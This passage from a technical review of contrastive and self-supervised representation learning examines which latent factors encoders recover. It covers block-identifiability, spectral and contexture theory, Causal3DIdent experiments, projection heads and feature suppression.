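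Yao and colleagues state this rule for complements of any size, but independence is enough only when the complement is a single number. Eastwood and colleagues need that restriction for a similar step in their proof. Position, for example, has two coordinates. If objects are equally likely to lie in every direction from the centre of the frame, we could rotate each position about the centre by an angle that depends on the object's shape. The rotated position would still be independent of shape, so we couldn't use independence to tell it from the true position.

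A designer can sometimes create the independence. Eastwood and colleagues note that their condition holds if the augmentation replaces each style factor with a random value that doesn't depend on the original. If the augmentation only shifts the original value, and style depends on content, they think recovering the individual style factors is probably infeasible.

The two blocks concatenated already determine every factor in the union, although they contain the common factors twice. The condition for the union is therefore stricter than necessary if we only want the information about these factors.

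### An example with two images and a caption

One of Yao and colleagues' tests has three views: an image of an object, a second image, and a caption for the first.

| Views | Shared factors |
|---|---|
| First image and second image | shape, background colour |
| First image and caption | shape, position |
| Second image and caption | shape |
| All three | shape |

The intersection of the first two blocks is shape, which matches what all three views share. Removing the second block from the first leaves background colour, which the complement rule recovers because it is independent of shape in the causal graph behind the images. The rule doesn't recover position, because position depends on shape in that graph. The union rule fails for the same reason.

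In a related run, only hues and rotations changed, so all three views shared shape and position. The encoders recovered both position coordinates with an $R^2$ of 1.00 and identified the shape about 82% of the time from the images and 85% from the text. The score was 0.00 for the spotlight's position but 0.87 for the object's hue, even though hues differed between the images. Hue may have been predictable because it depends on the shared factors, or because the encoders hadn't fully discarded it.

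Yao and colleagues could check for this kind of dependence in their numerical experiment, which had six latent variables and four views that each left out a different one. When the variables were independent, the learned blocks predicted the shared variables with an $R^2$ near 1 and the others near 0. When they were dependent, the block common to all four views also predicted the four variables outside it. Predicting those four from the true shared variables gave scores of 0.32, 0.65, 0.58 and 0.71. The learned block's scores were close to these, so dependence explains nearly all of what it could predict about the four variables.

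The learned coordinates in this experiment were also close to the true variables, with average linear correlations between 0.74 and 0.97 depending on the views and the dependence. These networks didn't produce extreme distortions like the stirred square, though such distortions are possible in theory.

With three rendered images, the encoders recovered the shared factors less completely. When only positions changed, they identified the class perfectly and recovered the background hue with a score of 0.92. But they scored 0.00 for the spotlight's hue and below 0.30 for the object's rotation, although both were meant to stay fixed. Yao and colleagues partly blame the finite dataset. They had to pair each image with the closest one available, so factors that should have matched often differed slightly. Two models that should recover the same factors could therefore each miss some, and might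 miss different ones.

Overlapping blocks can also help separate individual factors. On two image datasets, Yao and colleagues' method scored 0.42 and 0.30 out of 1 for disentanglement, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for Ada-GVAE, an earlier method that reconstructs the images.

### Keeping a block for each augmentation

A model trained on both crops and colour changes would ideally keep only shape, so it would lose the position that A keeps and the hue and lighting that B keeps. Koyama, Miyato and Fukumizu (2022), in *Invariance-adapted decomposition and Lasso-type contrastive learning*, propose keeping all of these factors and grouping them into separate blocks of coordinates by which augmentations leave them fixed. In the running example, one block would hold shape, which both augmentations preserve, a second would hold position, which only colour changes preserve, and a third would hold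 hue and lighting, which only crops preserve. A's content is then the first two blocks, and B's is the first and third.

The method's loss sums the absolute differences between partners across all coordinates. This favours representations in which an augmentation changes only a few coordinates. In a linear test with six latent dimensions, the method recovered the correct blocks for every augmentation, up to their order. On handwritten digits with random colours and rotations, colour changes and rotations affected almost entirely separate coordinates, with a measured overlap of 0.00012, compared with 0.0016 for SimCLR. The representation also predicted colour differences with about a fifth of SimCLR's error, though it was slightly worse at identifying digits (58% accuracy against 61%).

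Koyama and colleagues prove that these blocks are unique, up to mixing within each block, but only under a strong condition. For every block, some augmentation must leave that block fixed while being able to move all the others to any value. The running example can't meet this condition because no augmentation changes shape, so the position block could still hold a version of position that depends on shape, as with the complement rule.

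### Invariance without matched pairs

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove a more general result that doesn't need matched pairs. The invariant property can be a factor's exact value, as in A's pairs, or only its probability distribution. For example, two collections of photographs from different rooms might contain the same mix of shapes under different lighting, even though no photograph in one has a partner in the other. An encoder recovers each invariant block if it keeps all the information about that block and if letting its output depend on any other factor would break the invariance. They show that 30 earlier identifiability results are special cases.

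They tested this with a chain of three variables, where the first influences the second, which influences the third. They gave the second variable a new distribution and cut its links to both neighbours, while the third continued to follow the second's old values. This makes no sense as a causal intervention, but it leaves the distributions of the first and third variables unchanged. The learned block predicted those two with $R^2$ scores of 0.863 and 0.872, but the second with only 0.065.

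In principle, a model trained on matched pairs and one trained on unmatched collections could recover the same factors if the same factors are invariant in both. The theory gives no general guarantee for factors that no invariance covers. They may be recoverable if they are independent of the invariant factors and the encoder keeps all the information in its input, but contrastive training usually encourages the encoder to discard them.

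## What happens when views weaken a factor without erasing it?

Under the block-identifiability theorem, a factor counts as style whether it changes slightly or completely between paired views. Real augmentations change some factors much more than others. A crop usually moves an object a long way in the frame but changes the picture's average brightness only a little, and Rusak and colleagues point out that blurring changes sharpness only moderately.

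To treat weakening as a matter of degree, we first measure how well the pairs preserve each factor. Suppose a factor takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. If it flips in 5% of pairs, the correlation between partners is 0.9, and if it flips in 40% of pairs, the correlation is 0.2. At 50% the correlation is zero and the pairs have erased the factor, because its value in one view doesn't help predict its value in the other. A factor that never flips has a correlation of 1 and counts as content.

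### The directions that pairs preserve best

In symbols, the positive-pair kernel of two observations is

$$K(x, x') = \frac{p_+(x, x')}{p(x)\,p(x')},$$

where $p_+$ is the probability that they occur as a pair. Johnson, El Hanchi and Maddison (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions*, extend van den Oord and colleagues' result about InfoNCE to two other contrastive losses, for which this kernel is also the best possible similarity score.

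To see what the kernel favours, imagine hopping from a picture to one of its partners, then to a partner of that picture, and so on. Some quantities change quickly along this walk and others slowly. An eigenfunction $\varphi$ is a quantity whose average value after one hop is a fixed fraction of its current value:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(x') \mid x\big] = \lambda\, \varphi(x).$$

The fraction $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. A constant has an eigenvalue of 1, and the factor that flips in 5% of pairs has an eigenvalue of 0.9, as long as its flips don't depend on anything else in the picture. If we scale an eigenfunction to mean zero and variance one, the average squared difference between partners is $2 - 2\lambda$, which is 0.2 when $\lambda = 0.9$ and 1.6 when $\lambda = 0.2$.

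Now take an encoder with $k$ outputs, and prevent collapse by requiring the outputs to be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one. Researchers call such outputs whitened. We can write any one output as a weighted sum of eigenfunctions, $\sum_i c_i \varphi_i$, with squared weights that add up to 1. Its average squared difference between partners is then

$$\sum_i (2 - 2\lambda_i)\, c_i^2.$$

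Shifting weight to an eigenfunction with a lower eigenvalue always increases the loss, so a single output should be the non-constant eigenfunction with the largest eigenvalue. A second output must be uncorrelated with the first, so the best choice is the eigenfunction with the next largest eigenvalue. In general, the encoder does best when its $k$ outputs span the top $k$ non-constant eigenfunctions. Any rotation of these outputs does equally well because it preserves both the distances and the whitening.

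Johnson and colleagues also show why these directions are useful. Suppose we want to predict a quantity with a linear readout, and know only that it changes little within pairs. Among all $k$-dimensional representations, the top $k$ eigenfunctions give the smallest worst-case error.

### Contexture theory and the size of the network

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025) extend this account beyond augmented images in *Contextures*. They call whatever accompanies an input its context, which can be an altered copy, a human label, a neighbour in a graph or the output of another model. The joint distribution of input and context determines an ordered list of functions, just as the positive-pair kernel does. Zhai and colleagues prove that many training objectives are optimised by learning the space spanned by the first $d$ functions on this list, where $d$ is the number of outputs. Some objectives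 reweight the list first, as supervised classification does by giving more weight to larger classes.

This target does not depend on the size of the network. A larger network can only approximate it better, and once the approximation is close, enlarging the network further helps little. On this account, large models trained on the same association should learn similar representations, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. But Zhai and colleagues point out that people design contexts, which makes the target more subjective than an "underlying reality".

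Their scaling experiment used the abalone dataset, a table of shellfish measurements. The context of each input was one of its 30 nearest neighbours, picked at random. The dataset was small enough that the researchers could compute the first 128 functions exactly. They then trained fully connected networks of different widths and depths, each with 128 outputs. They used the VICReg loss, which needs no negative examples and keeps the outputs varied and uncorrelated. They repeated each configuration 15 times.

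The best networks came close to the exact solution. Their score on canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well linear maps can match two representations, reached 0.9, and their mutual nearest-neighbour score was above 0.8. The nearest-neighbour score in Huh and colleagues' experiments is usually below 0.2, but those experiments compare separately trained models, which is a harder test than comparing a network with its own mathematical target. With three hidden layers, agreement peaked at a width of 512 and fell in wider networks. A wider network can represent everything a narrower one can, so the researchers suspect that the wider networks were harder to optimize in the same number of steps. One small table of data is weak evidence about large image models, but it does show a case in which widening the network stopped helping for a reason unrelated to the data.

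The number of outputs stayed at 128 throughout. Adding outputs changes the target by including more functions from the list. If two models have different contexts, widening their networks brings each one closer to its own target, but only adding outputs can make the targets overlap more.

The theory also implies that a context can be too strongly or too weakly associated with the input. If the context were independent of the input, every non-constant eigenfunction would have eigenvalue 0, and if it were a copy of the input, every eigenvalue would be 1. In both cases, the pairs would provide no basis for choosing among non-constant functions. On two tabular datasets, Zhai and colleagues found that prediction error was higher at both extremes than in between.

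### When pairs disturb every factor equally

An eigenfunction can be a curved function of several factors, so learning the top $k$ of them doesn't always mean recovering the factors. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* gives conditions under which an encoder trained with InfoNCE recovers all the factors up to a rotation or reflection. The latent vector $z$ must be a point on a sphere, with every point equally likely. Its partner $z'$ must follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere, centred on $z$:

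$$p(z' \mid z) \propto e^{\kappa\, z \cdot z'}.$$

A larger $\kappa$ keeps positive pairs closer together. The theorem also assumes that no two latent vectors produce the same image, that the number of negative samples is infinite, and that a sufficiently flexible, differentiable encoder has reached the global minimum.

Let $h(z)$ be the representation of the picture rendered from $z$. The InfoNCE loss contains an implicit guess about how partners are distributed, $q_h(z' \mid z) \propto e^{h(z)\cdot h(z')/\tau}$. With infinitely many impostors, the loss equals the cross-entropy between the true distribution and this guess, plus a constant. It is therefore lowest when the two match, which requires

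$$h(z)\cdot h(z') = \tau\kappa\; z \cdot z' \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

The encoder then preserves every angle between latent vectors, so it can only rotate, reflect or uniformly rescale the sphere. The same result follows from the spectral account, because these pairs are distributed the same way in every direction on the sphere, so all the coordinates of $z$ share the largest non-constant eigenvalue.

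In tests with ten latent factors and a randomly chosen nonlinear renderer, a linear map from the representation explained 99.4% of the variance in the factors when every assumption held. The score stayed between 98.1% and 99.9% when the researchers changed the distribution of the latent vectors, of their positive partners, or of both. It fell sharply once the latent vectors were more tightly bunched than the partners of any one vector, because positive pairs were then no closer together than negative pairs. The researchers also prove that when the factors fill a box, the encoder recovers each one separately, up to order, sign and scale, if the pair distribution depends on a suitable non-Euclidean distance and the loss uses the same distance.

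*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) applies the idea of matching a pair distribution to self-supervised methods in general. In its analysis, SimCLR assumes the uniform sphere and the von Mises–Fisher distribution, while VICReg assumes that partners scatter around each other in flat space with the same normal distribution in every direction. Choosing a loss therefore involves guessing how views disturb the factors.

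### When pairs disturb some factors more than others

The mismatched distributions in those tests still disturbed all ten factors by equal amounts. Rusak and colleagues dropped that condition and gave each factor its own concentration $\Lambda_i$:

$$p(z' \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \Lambda_i\, (z'_i - z_i)^2\Big).$$

A factor with a high concentration behaves almost like content. The modified loss AnInfoNCE learns a separate weight for each coordinate in the distance between two representations. Its minimizers provably recover the factors up to rotations among factors with equal concentrations, so factors that change by different amounts between paired views don't mix.

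In one experiment, five of ten factors had a concentration of 5, and the researchers varied the concentration of the other five. When it was 25, the first five scattered about 2.2 times as widely as the rest. After training with ordinary InfoNCE, a linear readout explained almost none of the variance in the more variable factors. After training with AnInfoNCE, it explained most of that variance over a wide range of settings. The encoder had ten outputs in both cases, so a shortage of outputs doesn't explain the failure. Ordinary InfoNCE weights every direction equally, and Zaliaduonis and colleagues showed that shrinking the directions that vary within pairs can lower its loss.

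Nonlinear readouts can do badly too. In a test on Causal3DIdent, with pairs made by varying the renderer's true factors, the nonlinear $R^2$ was 0.24 with InfoNCE and 0.94 with AnInfoNCE.

The results on photographs were less straightforward. Nobody knows the true factors behind photographs, so the researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect the augmentations from the representation. Guessing would give 50%.

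| Dataset | Loss | Accuracy on classes | Average accuracy on augmentations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE kept more of what the augmentations had changed, but its representations were worse for recognizing objects. Rusak and colleagues attribute this to the augmentations. On handwritten digits, they found that augmented partners don't scatter in a single bell shape and can even form two clusters. Neither loss assumes this kind of scatter. With colour changes alone on Causal3DIdent, AnInfoNCE improved both class accuracy (from 90% to 98%) and nonlinear recovery of the factors (from 0.41 to 0.85). When they combined several augmentations, recovery still improved, from 0.51 to 0.65, but class accuracy fell from 100% to 84%. One weight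 per factor seems too simple to describe several augmentations acting together.

### When two models have the same pairs, or nearly the same

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) uses the spectral account to compare separately trained models. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting one view's representation from another's. The paper's analysis covers the simplest case, in which one view's representation serves unchanged as the prediction of the other's, so training pulls the representations of paired views together, as before.

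They imagine a world with a finite number of states $z$, each with probability $p(z)$. Every modality, such as photographs or text, has its own renderer $f_m$ and its own encoder $g_m$. A distribution $\pi$ determines how often two states form a positive pair. Their Theorem 1 says that if all the modalities share $\pi$, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then

$$g_m(f_m(z)) = Q_m\, h^*(z),$$

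where $h^*$ is one representation of the world's states and $Q_m$ is a rotation or reflection. The proof is short. The loss depends only on which representation each state receives and on how often states form pairs, so a renderer that gives every state a different observation merely relabels the inputs. All the models are then solving the same problem.

This conclusion is stronger than block-identifiability, which allows two models with the same content to differ by any invertible function. It also needs stronger premises, because the pairs must match in how often they occur as well as in which factors they fix, and the solution must be unique. For whitened representations, Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness when there is a gap between the $k$-th and $(k+1)$-th non-constant eigenvalues. If pairs held a continuous factor exactly fixed, every function of that factor would have an eigenvalue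 of 1, and no $k$ would have such a gap. The two models could then differ by distortions as extreme as the stirred square.

Theorem 2 covers two models whose pairs differ. Let $K_A$ and $K_B$ be matrices with entries $\pi(z,z')/\sqrt{p(z)\,p(z')}$, which are a rescaled form of the positive-pair kernel, and let $\Phi_A$ and $\Phi_B$ be the models' whitened representations. Then

$$\min_Q \Big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Phi_A(z) - Q\,\Phi_B(z)\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2} \le \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\, \min\Big(\sqrt{k}\,\lVert K_A - K_B\rVert_2,\; \lVert K_A - K_B\rVert_F\Big).$$

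The left side is the typical distance between the two representations of a state after the best rotation. On the right, $\delta$ is the gap after B's $k$-th eigenvalue. The first norm is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference, and the second is the square root of the sum of the difference's squared entries. Two models must therefore agree closely if the difference between their pairs is small compared with the gap. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance never exceeded 18% of the bound.

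Both theorems assume a finite world, unlimited data and perfect optimization. They also require every observation to determine its state completely, although a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and they require the states to occur with the same frequencies in every modality. Balestriero and LeCun prove uniqueness for whitening but only assume it for LeJEPA, the loss they use in practice, which pushes the representations towards a normal distribution. Theorem 2 applies only to representations made of the top eigenfunctions, and none of their experiments satisfies the conditions of Theorem 1 exactly. The theorems do not specify where shared pairs might come from, but Balestriero and LeCun favour pairs of natural observations of one scene over augmentations or next-token prediction.

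### An example with two factors

In a simple version of the running example with models A and B, pictures differ only in position $u$ (left or right) and hue $v$ (red or blue). Each factor is +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally likely, and the views disturb the two factors independently. Model A's colour changes now also shift the object occasionally, so the correlation between the two views in a pair is 0.9 for position and 0.2 for hue. For model B's crops, these two correlations are swapped. With four kinds of picture, there are only three uncorrelated non-constant functions, which are the two factors and their product. The eigenvalue of the product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

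| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue for A | Eigenvalue for B |
|---|---|---|
| Position, $u$ | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hue, $v$ | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product, $uv$ | 0.18 | 0.18 |

With one output each, A learns position and B learns hue. Position and hue are uncorrelated, so the distance between the representations is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The gap and the largest eigenvalue of the difference between the matrices are both 0.7, so the bound is $2\sqrt{2}$, or about 2.83.

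With two outputs, A and B both learn position and hue, but in opposite orders. Swapping B's coordinates makes the representations identical, so the distance is zero. The bound is still about 140 because the gap after the second eigenvalue is only 0.02. Whitened representations with $k$ outputs are at most $\sqrt{2k}$ apart after the best rotation, so neither bound rules out any possible distance here. The bound is more useful when the pairs are similar. If B's pairs preserved position at 0.88 and hue at 0.22, the bound for one output would be about 0.09.

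The huge bound reflects a real sensitivity to small changes in the eigenvalues. Suppose B's crops disturbed position and hue in a slightly coordinated way, raising the eigenvalue of their product from 0.18 to 0.21. The product would replace position as B's second output, and the distance would jump from zero to 1.41. With limited data, an error of 0.03 in estimating the eigenvalues could have the same effect.

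Exact agreement also depends on whitening. The spectral contrastive loss, one of the three that Johnson and colleagues analyze, multiplies each eigenfunction by the square root of its eigenvalue. With two outputs, A would then weight position by 0.95 and hue by 0.45. In A, a picture's nearest neighbour would be the one that differs only in hue, while in B it would be the one that differs only in position. A linear map could still convert either representation into the other, but a mutual nearest-neighbour score based on one neighbour would be 0.

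An encoder needs more outputs to capture realistic factors than this example suggests. If a factor is normally distributed and pairs preserve it with a correlation of 0.9, the eigenfunctions based on the factor, its square, its cube and so on have eigenvalues of 0.9, 0.9², 0.9³ and so on. The first 15 of these eigenvalues are above 0.2, so an encoder would learn 15 functions of this factor before it learned a second factor with a correlation of 0.2. With several well-preserved factors, it would learn many more functions first.

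Finally, suppose B's crops erase position, so that its correlation and the eigenvalue of the product both fall to 0. B still learns hue first, but its second output can be position, the product or any blend of the two, because all of them give the same loss. If training settles on the product, A and B are 1.41 apart again. A third whitened output would bring position back, but only because this small world has no other functions left to learn. In a world with many factors, multiplying position by any function of the others gives another eigenfunction with an eigenvalue of 0, and the pairs don't distinguish position from these functions. The spectral contrastive loss would give all of them a weight of zero, however many outputs B had. Extra outputs can therefore recover a factor that the pairs only weaken, if the loss uses those outputs, but they can't reliably recover one that the pairs erase.

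## Which factors do ordinary image augmentations remove, and what survives them?

Crops and colour changes act on pixels, so engineers can only guess which latent factors they erase, weaken or leave alone. Measuring these effects requires images whose latent factors are known, so von Kügelgen and colleagues created Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered objects.

### Rendered objects with known factors

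Each picture shows a teapot, hare, dragon, cow, armadillo, horse or head against a coloured background and under a coloured spotlight. Besides the object's class, ten numbers determine the picture: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, one for the spotlight's position, and one each for the hues of the object, the spotlight and the background. The researchers drew the class, the background hue, and the spotlight's position and hue independently. The object's position, rotation and hue depend on its class, and its position and hue also depend on its surroundings.

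Some positive pairs came from ordinary augmentations of the pixels. Others came from changing chosen factors in the renderer, which keeps every other factor fixed. For each kind of pair, an encoder with eight outputs was trained using InfoNCE, then tested on how well its outputs predicted the true factors. The table gives accuracy for class, where guessing would score about 0.14, and $R^2$ for the other factors.

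| How the pairs differ | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Background hue | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| New hues in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| New positions in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
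| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| New positions and hues in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |

The table omits the spotlight's hue, for which none of these encoders scored above 0.09.

As expected, colour distortion removed nearly all information about hue, and the encoders trained on crops alone lost the object's position. More surprisingly, with ordinary augmentations the encoder identified the object's class reliably only when the researchers combined crops with colour distortion. None of the augmentations changes the class, so it should always count as content, as it does when the renderer makes the pairs.

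### Why the encoder can lose the class

With small crops, the encoder kept only the background hue. Almost any patch of a picture shows some background, and its hue is often enough to tell one picture from another. The SimCLR paper conjectures that encoders use the same shortcut on photographs. Crops that miss the object can't be the main problem here, because the same crops with colour distortion gave perfect class accuracy. The crops contained shape information, but the encoder didn't need it until colour distortion made hue useless.

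The other columns suggest the same explanation. Adding colour distortion to small crops raises the rotation score from 0.00 to 0.56 and the spotlight position score from 0.00 to 0.93. Adding an augmentation can't make a factor vary less within pairs, so crops alone can't have erased these factors, and the encoder trained on crops alone had not learned them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues instead interpret the low rotation scores for crops as a sign that crops turn rotation into style.

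The researchers' scores also don't support their conclusion that crops and colour distortion together isolate class as the only content. One coordinate of the object's position, $z$, is independent of every other factor in the dataset, so an encoder that kept only class would score zero on it. The two encoders trained with both augmentations scored 0.68 and 0.70 on $z$.

Colour distortion alone is harder to explain, because it leaves the object's outline in place. The researchers attribute its effect to the encoder learning something else that the distortion leaves unchanged. For example, a colour distortion applies one setting to the whole picture, so some relations between the colours of different regions may survive it. The encoder could use these relations to match two views of the same picture without recognizing the object. This is only one possibility, because the researchers didn't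 identify the shortcut.

Barlow Twins showed the same general pattern, but how much of each factor survived also depended on the loss. With small crops and colour distortion, the encoder identified the class 81% of the time and scored 0.85 for background hue. With the same augmentations but ten times as much weight on the loss term that decorrelates the outputs, class accuracy rose to 99% and the hue score fell to 0.16.

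A test on over a million real, low-resolution photographs of objects on a robotic arm was less encouraging. With crops and colour distortion together, the encoder scored 1.00 for camera height and 0.00 for object shape. Even a network trained with labels scored only 0.25 for shape on the unaltered photographs, so shape may just be hard to see at this resolution.

### The costs of a wrong invariance

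Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained rough equivalents of models A and B on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used MoCo, a contrastive method that keeps a long queue of impostors. Their "appearance" model, like model A, used colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur. Their "spatial" model, like model B, used crops and horizontal flips. A default model used all of these augmentations.

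They then altered 1,000 photographs and measured the cosine similarity between the representations of each photograph and its altered copy. A score of 1 means the alteration made no difference.

| Alteration | Untrained network | Appearance model | Spatial model | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of hue | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| Greyscale | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Rotation | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
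| Shift in position | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Crop | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The spatial model was more sensitive to hue than an untrained network, as we would expect if it relied on hue to match crops. It also became less sensitive to rotation, although its training included no rotated pictures. Its score for crops was only 0.25, so training on an augmentation does not guarantee that the representation ignores it.

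These differences partly carried over to real changes in a scene. The spatial model was more stable than the appearance model across photographs of objects from different viewpoints, scoring 0.88 against 0.64. The appearance model was more stable when the colour temperature of the light on textured materials changed (0.99 against 0.78), but the spatial model was more stable under other changes in the illumination of objects (0.90 against 0.79). The running example uses colour changes to vary the lighting, but these results suggest that they imitate a change in the light's colour much better than other changes in lighting.

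The appearance and spatial models each did better on tasks that needed information the other had learned to discard. The appearance model was better at estimating an object's pose, and the spatial model was better at estimating its colour. Recognition tasks generally favoured the default or spatial model. Combining features from several models gave good results on all the tasks, so the models must have encoded partly different information.

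In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without random rotations, and tested whether a linear classifier could tell which of four orientations a photograph was in. Adding rotation reduced accuracy at identifying orientation from 61.1% to 43.3% (chance is 25%). It reduced object classification accuracy from 81.0% to 79.4%, so the lost information was somewhat useful for recognizing objects too.

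They also tried rotating both members of each pair by the same angle. Both views then share the same orientation, so it counts as content, and by the block-identifiability theorem an ideal encoder would keep it. Accuracy on the rotation test was still only 45.5%, presumably because the encoder could tell matching views from other images by their objects and backgrounds, without using orientation.

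### Why style can remain predictable

Style can remain predictable from a representation for several reasons, which have different consequences for what two models share. One reason is that style can depend on content, as the three coordinates of an object's position in Causal3DIdent show. Hares tend to have lower values of $y$ than cows, so class helps to predict $y$. Whether an object tends towards the left or right in $x$ depends on its class and the spotlight's position together, so class alone does not predict it. No other factor predicts $z$. When the renderer changed all the positions within pairs, the encoder scored 0.01 for $x$, 0.47 for $y$ and 0.01 for $z$. These scores are what we would expect from an encoder that discards position and keeps class.

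The same reasoning explains the object's hue, which scores about 0.3 whenever the hues vary and the encoder identifies the class.

Style can also survive augmentation because the encoder has spare outputs. The synthetic experiment showed that an encoder with more outputs than content factors uses some of its outputs for style. Networks in practice often have hundreds or thousands of outputs, so this may be common.

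Training can also leave a representation only partly invariant to an augmentation. In *Improving Transformation Invariance in Contrastive Representation Learning*, Foster, Pukdee and Rainforth (2020) trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and used linear regression to predict how much an augmentation had changed a picture's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The regression's error was 0.0353, compared with 0.0408 for always guessing the average, so it explained about 13% of the variance. That may understate how much colour information survived, because the regression was given only the altered picture's representation, and a dark picture may have been dark before the augmentation.

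When the researchers then added a penalty on how quickly the representation changes with the colour settings, the regression could no longer beat a constant guess, and classification accuracy improved. For these pictures, the leftover colour information had evidently hurt classification more than it helped.

An encoder may also learn to ignore the variation in its training pairs but not new variation of the same kind. *CIPER* (Xu and Triesch, 2023) used videos of objects recorded in several settings, such as a kitchen or a garden, and paired views of one object from different recording sessions, so that the session counted as style. A linear classifier could still identify the session from the representation 96.8% of the time. But the training videos came from only two sessions and the test used nine others, so the encoder could have learned to ignore the difference between two backgrounds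 without learning to ignore backgrounds in general. An untrained network scored 81.3%, so much of this information survives even without training.

However, when paired images of rendered objects differed in viewpoint, regression recovered the viewpoint with an $R^2$ of only 0.13, close to the 0.11 of an untrained network. This result is hard to compare directly with the previous one, because the earlier test sorts pictures into nine categories and this one estimates three continuous numbers.

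### Reading the layer before the projection head

Some of the style that researchers find in trained models is there because they read a different layer from the one the loss acts on. SimCLR and similar methods place a small network, the projection head, between the main network, or backbone, and the loss. After training, engineers usually discard the head and use the backbone's output, but the theorem applies to the head's output. If the head maps two different backbone outputs to the same point, the loss is the same for both, so the backbone can keep style without increasing the loss.

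Von Kügelgen and colleagues also tested a layer before the final projection, with 100 outputs instead of eight. In the runs that varied positions in the renderer, scores were higher at this layer than at the output, rising from 0.01 to 0.75 for $z$ and from 0.00 to 0.59 for the spotlight's position. These are large increases for factors that class can't predict, although the researchers say that style scores were not significantly higher at this layer.

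They argue that the earlier layer helps because it keeps more content, and their results support this. In the runs that changed only hues, $z$ never differed within a pair, but the final output scored just 0.15 for it, compared with 0.88 for the earlier layer. The choice of pairs made little difference to how well the earlier layer captured rotation, with an average score of about 0.69 when rotation was fixed within pairs and 0.61 when it varied.

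Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, found similar effects on photographs. They trained a generator to produce pictures from a network's representation, then generated several pictures from the same representation. Features common to all the pictures are probably encoded in the representation, while features that vary probably aren't. For SimCLR and DINO, the backbone kept an object's scale, the colours of the background, and whether the picture was in greyscale. The head kept only scale. This method can reveal factors that nobody thought to label, but it relies on comparing samples by eye.

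*Guillotine Regularization* (2022) tests whether the projection head is useful because the training pairs don't match the later task. On ImageNet, removing the head can raise accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But when Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues trained SimCLR on pairs of different photographs from the same class, instead of altered copies of one photograph, the head's output became better than the backbone's for classifying ImageNet pictures. Pairing similar photographs found by a trained network also narrowed the gap between head and backbone on several tasks. With ordinary augmentations, the last layers of the head lost information about a golden retriever's breed, while the model trained on class pairs kept it.

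Layers close to a training objective may specialize in it, and this effect isn't specific to self-supervised learning. In a network trained with labels to predict an object's rotation, the last layer was best for predicting rotation, but layers three to five steps earlier were better for factors such as the spotlight's position. In SimCLR, the best layer also differed between factors, so no single layer shows everything the network has kept.

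### When an easy feature suppresses the others

Feature suppression occurs when one shared feature crowds out another, as background hue did with small crops. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built three datasets to study it. In the first, they copied a handwritten digit onto nine places in an ImageNet photograph before making the two views, and controlled how many different digits the dataset contained. In the second, each picture showed two digits, one of fixed size and one that they made larger. In the third, they gave each picture extra channels that held a random number in binary, identical in both views.

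"Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses" reports that a few bits of an easily learned feature shared between views could suppress other features or even prevent the encoder from learning them. Features of large objects also suppressed those of small ones.

The random number shows why so little information is enough. Suppose an encoder ignores the photograph, reads only the number, and separates different numbers completely. With 256 candidates, an 8-bit number would reduce the loss from 5.5, the level of random guessing, to about 0.57 on average, because some wrong candidates have the same number as the correct one. A 12-bit number would reduce it to about 0.04. Once the encoder has learned the number, recognizing the object can hardly lower the loss further.

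Shared features don't always suppress one another. When Chen, Luo and Li trained SimCLR on pictures with eight digits of equal size in random places, a linear classifier could recognize single digits with 98.9% accuracy, the same as after training on one digit per picture. With 16 digits, accuracy was 96.4%. Suppression seems to depend on whether one feature is much easier to use than the rest.

*Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) proves that lowering the InfoNCE loss further doesn't necessarily stop an encoder from suppressing features. For any feature, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the minimum loss.

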